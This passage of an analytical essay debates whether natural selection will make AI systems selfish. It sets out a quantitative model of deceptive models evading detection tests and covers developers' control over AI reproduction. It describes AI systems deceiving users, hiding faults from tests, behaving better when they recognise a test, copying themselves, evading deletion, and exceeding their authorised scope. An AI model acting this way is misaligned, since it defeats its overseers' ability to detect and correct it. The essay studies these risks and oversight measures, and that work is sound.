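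Godfrey-Smith also holds that selection explains less when variation is directed. If developers work out how to improve a model's arithmetic and make the same change to all their new models, their understanding explains the improvement, which doesn't depend on worse models having fewer successors.

Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, objects to any use of biological metaphors for engineered systems, because engineers have a kind of responsibility for their work that nobody has for true evolution. The company head in the example chose to release the bolder model, even if competition explains why. The objection doesn't refute Hendrycks's prediction, since people can be responsible for something predictable. But governments can change what companies compete on, for example by making them pay for the harm their agents do.

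### Domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich gave the most detailed reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development may meet the three Lewontin conditions, but argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI, but his examples of the selfishness it produces come from wild species, such as lions that kill other males' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising cuckoo chicks. Dogs also meet the Lewontin conditions, yet people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding.

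Boudry and Friederich treat a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are still fully domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. If AIs began to reproduce without supervision, they would be feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous.

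They argue that the outcome of domestication depends on what the breeders want, which the Lewontin conditions don't specify. They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

They also use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which places evolving populations along several dimensions according to how typical they are of evolution by natural selection. AI is atypical in several ways. Companies borrow from one another, so lines of descent become tangled. They sometimes redesign a system instead of changing it gradually, and their engineers can partly predict the effects of a change. These differences make Darwinian explanations less useful, but they don't all make AI safer. Borrowing, for example, can spread a harmful trait that would otherwise have stayed within one company.

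Part of the disagreement comes from how broadly Hendrycks defines selfishness. By his definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it takes over people's jobs, or charms its users so much that they would object to its removal, even if it has no concept of a human being. Boudry and Friederich point out that one could also say a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by giving it floppy ears. If "selfish" covers any trait that helps a system spread at some cost to people, selection will favour some selfish traits, but many of them will be fairly harmless. Hendrycks's worst predictions depend on a narrower claim, that buyers and developers will reward AIs for deceiving people and taking power from them.

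Boudry and Friederich doubt that competition will do this. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has many more uses than aircraft and that engineers understand AI less well. But breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, though they sometimes made mistakes, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

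The comparison with airlines is reassuring about faults that customers can see, such as crashes, which they hear about and want to avoid. But a person who gets bad advice from a flattering model may enjoy the conversation and never find out that the advice was bad, so competition could reward the fault.

An AI might also learn what its developers are looking for and hide its faults from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an AI that is already selfish would have a reason to, so the argument is nearly circular. They add that a Darwinian account needs selfishness to build up over many generations without developers successfully countering it. They are right that deception can't explain where the first selfish model came from. But selection can act on differences whatever their origin. Training can make a model deceptive by accident, as the experiments with insecure code showed, and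 a single round of selection could then make that trait more common.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, took up the question in *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. This distinction is close to Boudry and Friederich's between domesticated and feral AI.

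One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world where small computer programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody scores the programs, and parasites have evolved among them.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a less clear case. It takes a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think such methods bring AI closer to an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He is right that this is still breeding, although most of the work is automated.

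The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute involved in the work, explains that evolvable AI could also inherit traits its predecessors acquired. An AI agent could save a method it had discovered to a file, and the agent or its developers could copy that file to every successor, whereas a blacksmith's children aren't born with the muscles he developed at work. Steels calls the potential speed of such evolution "deeply alarming". But the same kind of inheritance preserves corrections. If developers train a model to be more honest, they can copy the corrected weights.

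Müller and colleagues also argue that domestication gives false reassurance. Farmers have mostly bred animals and plants for traits like fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect how easily people can control them. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry quotes this passage and answers that chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. This is good evidence that ability doesn't automatically bring a desire for power, but weaker evidence about control, because a chess program can't use its ability to recognise a safety test or change its own files.

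Another objection is that when a company publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, rival companies and criminals can all adapt it. They may select for holding users' attention or getting past filters, even if the company selected for obedience. Boudry replies that thousands of people with different preferences also bred the world's dogs and crops. He thinks this variety of preferences makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish.

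This depends on the preferences being different. On Hugging Face, developers with no central plan changed models' licences and tasks in mostly the same directions. Many independent developers could make models more flattering if most of their customers enjoy flattery, without any of them intending the overall result.

In July 2026 PNAS published a short version of Boudry's argument as a letter, "Domesticated, not feral". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that even breeding can go wrong because developers will have to judge complex systems by their "phenotype", or visible behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also argued that AI systems could gain leverage over people through deception and use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to replicate with inherited variation.

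They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this behaviour did not evolve, but say it makes an ecosystem possible. That is a fair use of the evidence. An AI that can copy itself could escape its breeders, though copying alone is not natural selection.

Müller and colleagues want governments to act on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible, because the possible harm includes the collapse of society. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that this kind of precaution ignores the benefits lost by giving up a technology, and gives opposition to nuclear energy as an example. He also notes, correctly, that breeders judged dogs by their visible traits for thousands of years, but the dogs didn't know that their breeders were testing them.

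Boudry's more fundamental objection is that language models don't deceive in the biological sense. A moth with misleading marks on its wings has descendants partly because the marks fool predators. He says that once a language model is in use, its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. But in his earlier essay he argued that deception reduces an AI's fitness, because companies retrain deceptive models. If being caught can reduce a model's influence on later models, then undetected deception can increase it, whether or not the model wants that, at least when the deception makes the model more popular.

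### Steering as an act on inheritance

When developers train every new model to the same specification, they introduce a transmission bias. That bias can cancel selection completely. Extra training did so in the earlier flattery example, but the developers there could measure flattery.

Suppose developers copy models exactly, and users' preferences would raise average flattery by one point in each generation. Half of this rise is open praise, which the company's test measures, and half is agreement with users' mistakes, which the test misses. The developers retrain each new generation until its test score returns to the original level. If selection stays equally strong, average flattery still rises by half a point per generation, or five points after ten generations, while the test shows no change.

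A fixed target limits how far a trait can rise, as the earlier calculation showed, but only if training pulls that trait back. Training may happen to weaken a trait that nobody has measured, but developers can't rely on this. The models that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write exploitable code kept doing so through several kinds of safety training.

Müller and colleagues' point about rare failures has the same consequence. If a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of 100,000, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 test conversations will contain no example. At a million conversations a day, users would encounter about ten of these failures daily. Developers would need roughly 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and more if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

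In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked people who warn of catastrophe from AI for a formal model of their argument. The Price equation alone is not such a model, as its defenders accept. A very simple model, which comes from neither Hendrycks nor his critics, shows which quantities matter when developers try to remove a trait.

Imagine that a few models deceive users in a way that makes them popular. Developers test every model before building on it and discard those they catch. The model has three quantities:

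- r is the number of successors that a deceptive model has if it passes the test, for every one that an honest model has.
- q is the fraction of a deceptive model's successors that are also deceptive.
- p is the chance that the test catches a deceptive model.

While deceptive models are rare, their number relative to honest models is multiplied in each generation by

r × q × (1 − p)

Deception spreads if this is greater than one. To stop it, developers need a value of p above 1 − 1/(rq):

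| Successors per deceptive model (r) | Detection needed if all successors inherit the trait | Detection needed if half inherit it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | none |
| 1.5 | 33% | none |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

Hendrycks expects competition to make r large. Boudry and Friederich expect customers, regulators and developers to keep r below one, so deception would decline even without a test. Müller and colleagues doubt that p will be high enough. Retention is q, and the table shows why some retention isn't enough to establish danger. If deceptive models have 1.5 times as many successors and half of those inherit the trait, deception dies out.

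The calculation assumes that honest models never have deceptive successors. If 1% of their successors became deceptive by accident, deception would not disappear. With a multiplier of 0.5, it would level off at about two deceptive models for every 100 honest ones.

It also treats p as fixed, although discarding the models that fail a test leaves the ones hardest to catch. Suppose a company has ten clumsy deceivers, which its test catches 90% of the time, and ten subtle ones, which it catches 10% of the time. The test catches half of the twenty, just enough to hold deception steady if r is 2 and every successor inherits its parent's type. But on average one clumsy deceiver and nine subtle ones survive. The same test catches only 18% of their successors, and deception starts to spread. To prevent this, developers would have to keep improving the test, or find signs of deception inside the model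 that don't depend on its behaviour.

### Control over reproduction as a remedy

Müller and colleagues recommend that people keep centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems, and according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research this control must be "absolute and complete". This is because they think partial control could make things worse. In another passage that Boudry quotes, they compare it to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. Attempts to delete escaped AIs would likewise spare those best at avoiding deletion.

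Boudry accepts this reasoning but expects a long arms race instead of a catastrophe. Computer viruses have evaded antivirus software for decades without destroying the internet, and parasites rarely kill off all their hosts. He thinks obedient AIs could help hunt down feral ones. Even so, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides of the PNAS exchange agree on the most specific measure.

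Complete control would be hard to achieve over models whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall every copy. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make a more limited proposal, that regulators check whether a system has the parts of an evolutionary loop: ways to create new instances, make lasting changes to them and vary those changes, along with selection pressures and access to the outside world. They note that an agent can already revise its own instructions, skills and memory while it runs, so a regulator who examined only the weights could miss much of what the agent passes on.

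Rana and Singh would require developers of powerful agents to record the ancestry of instructions, memories, adapters and merged models, and to keep the ability to revoke each version. They would prohibit agents from deploying themselves without supervision or acquiring cloud computers on their own. The ancestry records would also help researchers measure inheritance.

These rules deal mainly with unauthorised copies. They would not stop a company from approving thousands of copies of a model with a fault the company had not detected. In the simple model of deception, p could still be too low even if a company controlled every act of reproduction.

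### Who decides what later models inherit

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Engadget reported that OpenAI would use Astra's base model for later models.

The decision shows that a leading company can hold back a model even when competition is intense. This counts against the strongest version of Hendrycks's claim, in which competition leaves developers with almost no choice. But OpenAI had detected this fault, so the case is weak evidence about faults that tests miss. One cancelled release also doesn't show what the company would do if rivals kept taking its customers.

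Shelving a model does not end its lineage either. GPT-6.1 Astra may never have public users, but its base model can still have many successors. Whether those successors also exceed their authority depends on where the problem came from. If it came from training after the base model was finished, OpenAI may be able to avoid it by changing that training. If the base model makes the behaviour more likely, later models could inherit the tendency even if the base model doesn't show it itself, as happened with some of the cognitive biases in OLMo and T5. OpenAI could investigate this by giving a different base model the same further training and comparing the results.

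Anthropic's figures concern who does the work of making new models. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude, its AI system, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People supervise this work. Anthropic said it used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends partly on the judgement of the systems it describes.

The increase suggests that AI systems are taking a growing part in producing the variation among future models. It doesn't mean Claude decides 26% of what its successors inherit. Leading a project to make training cheaper may have no effect on a successor's character, while one decision about which version to build on could affect every later model. To know who controls inheritance, one would need to know who chooses the parent models, writes the training data and sets the tests, and how often people reject what Claude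 proposes.

By Boudry and Friederich's standard, Claude remains domesticated as long as people make the decisions about reproduction. They also argue that an AI in charge of its own improvement would not undergo blind selection, because it could plan its successors. But it would plan them by its own criteria, which might differ from those people would choose. Human supervision protects against this only as far as supervisors can recognise harmful changes, including any hidden in training data that a model has written for its successor.
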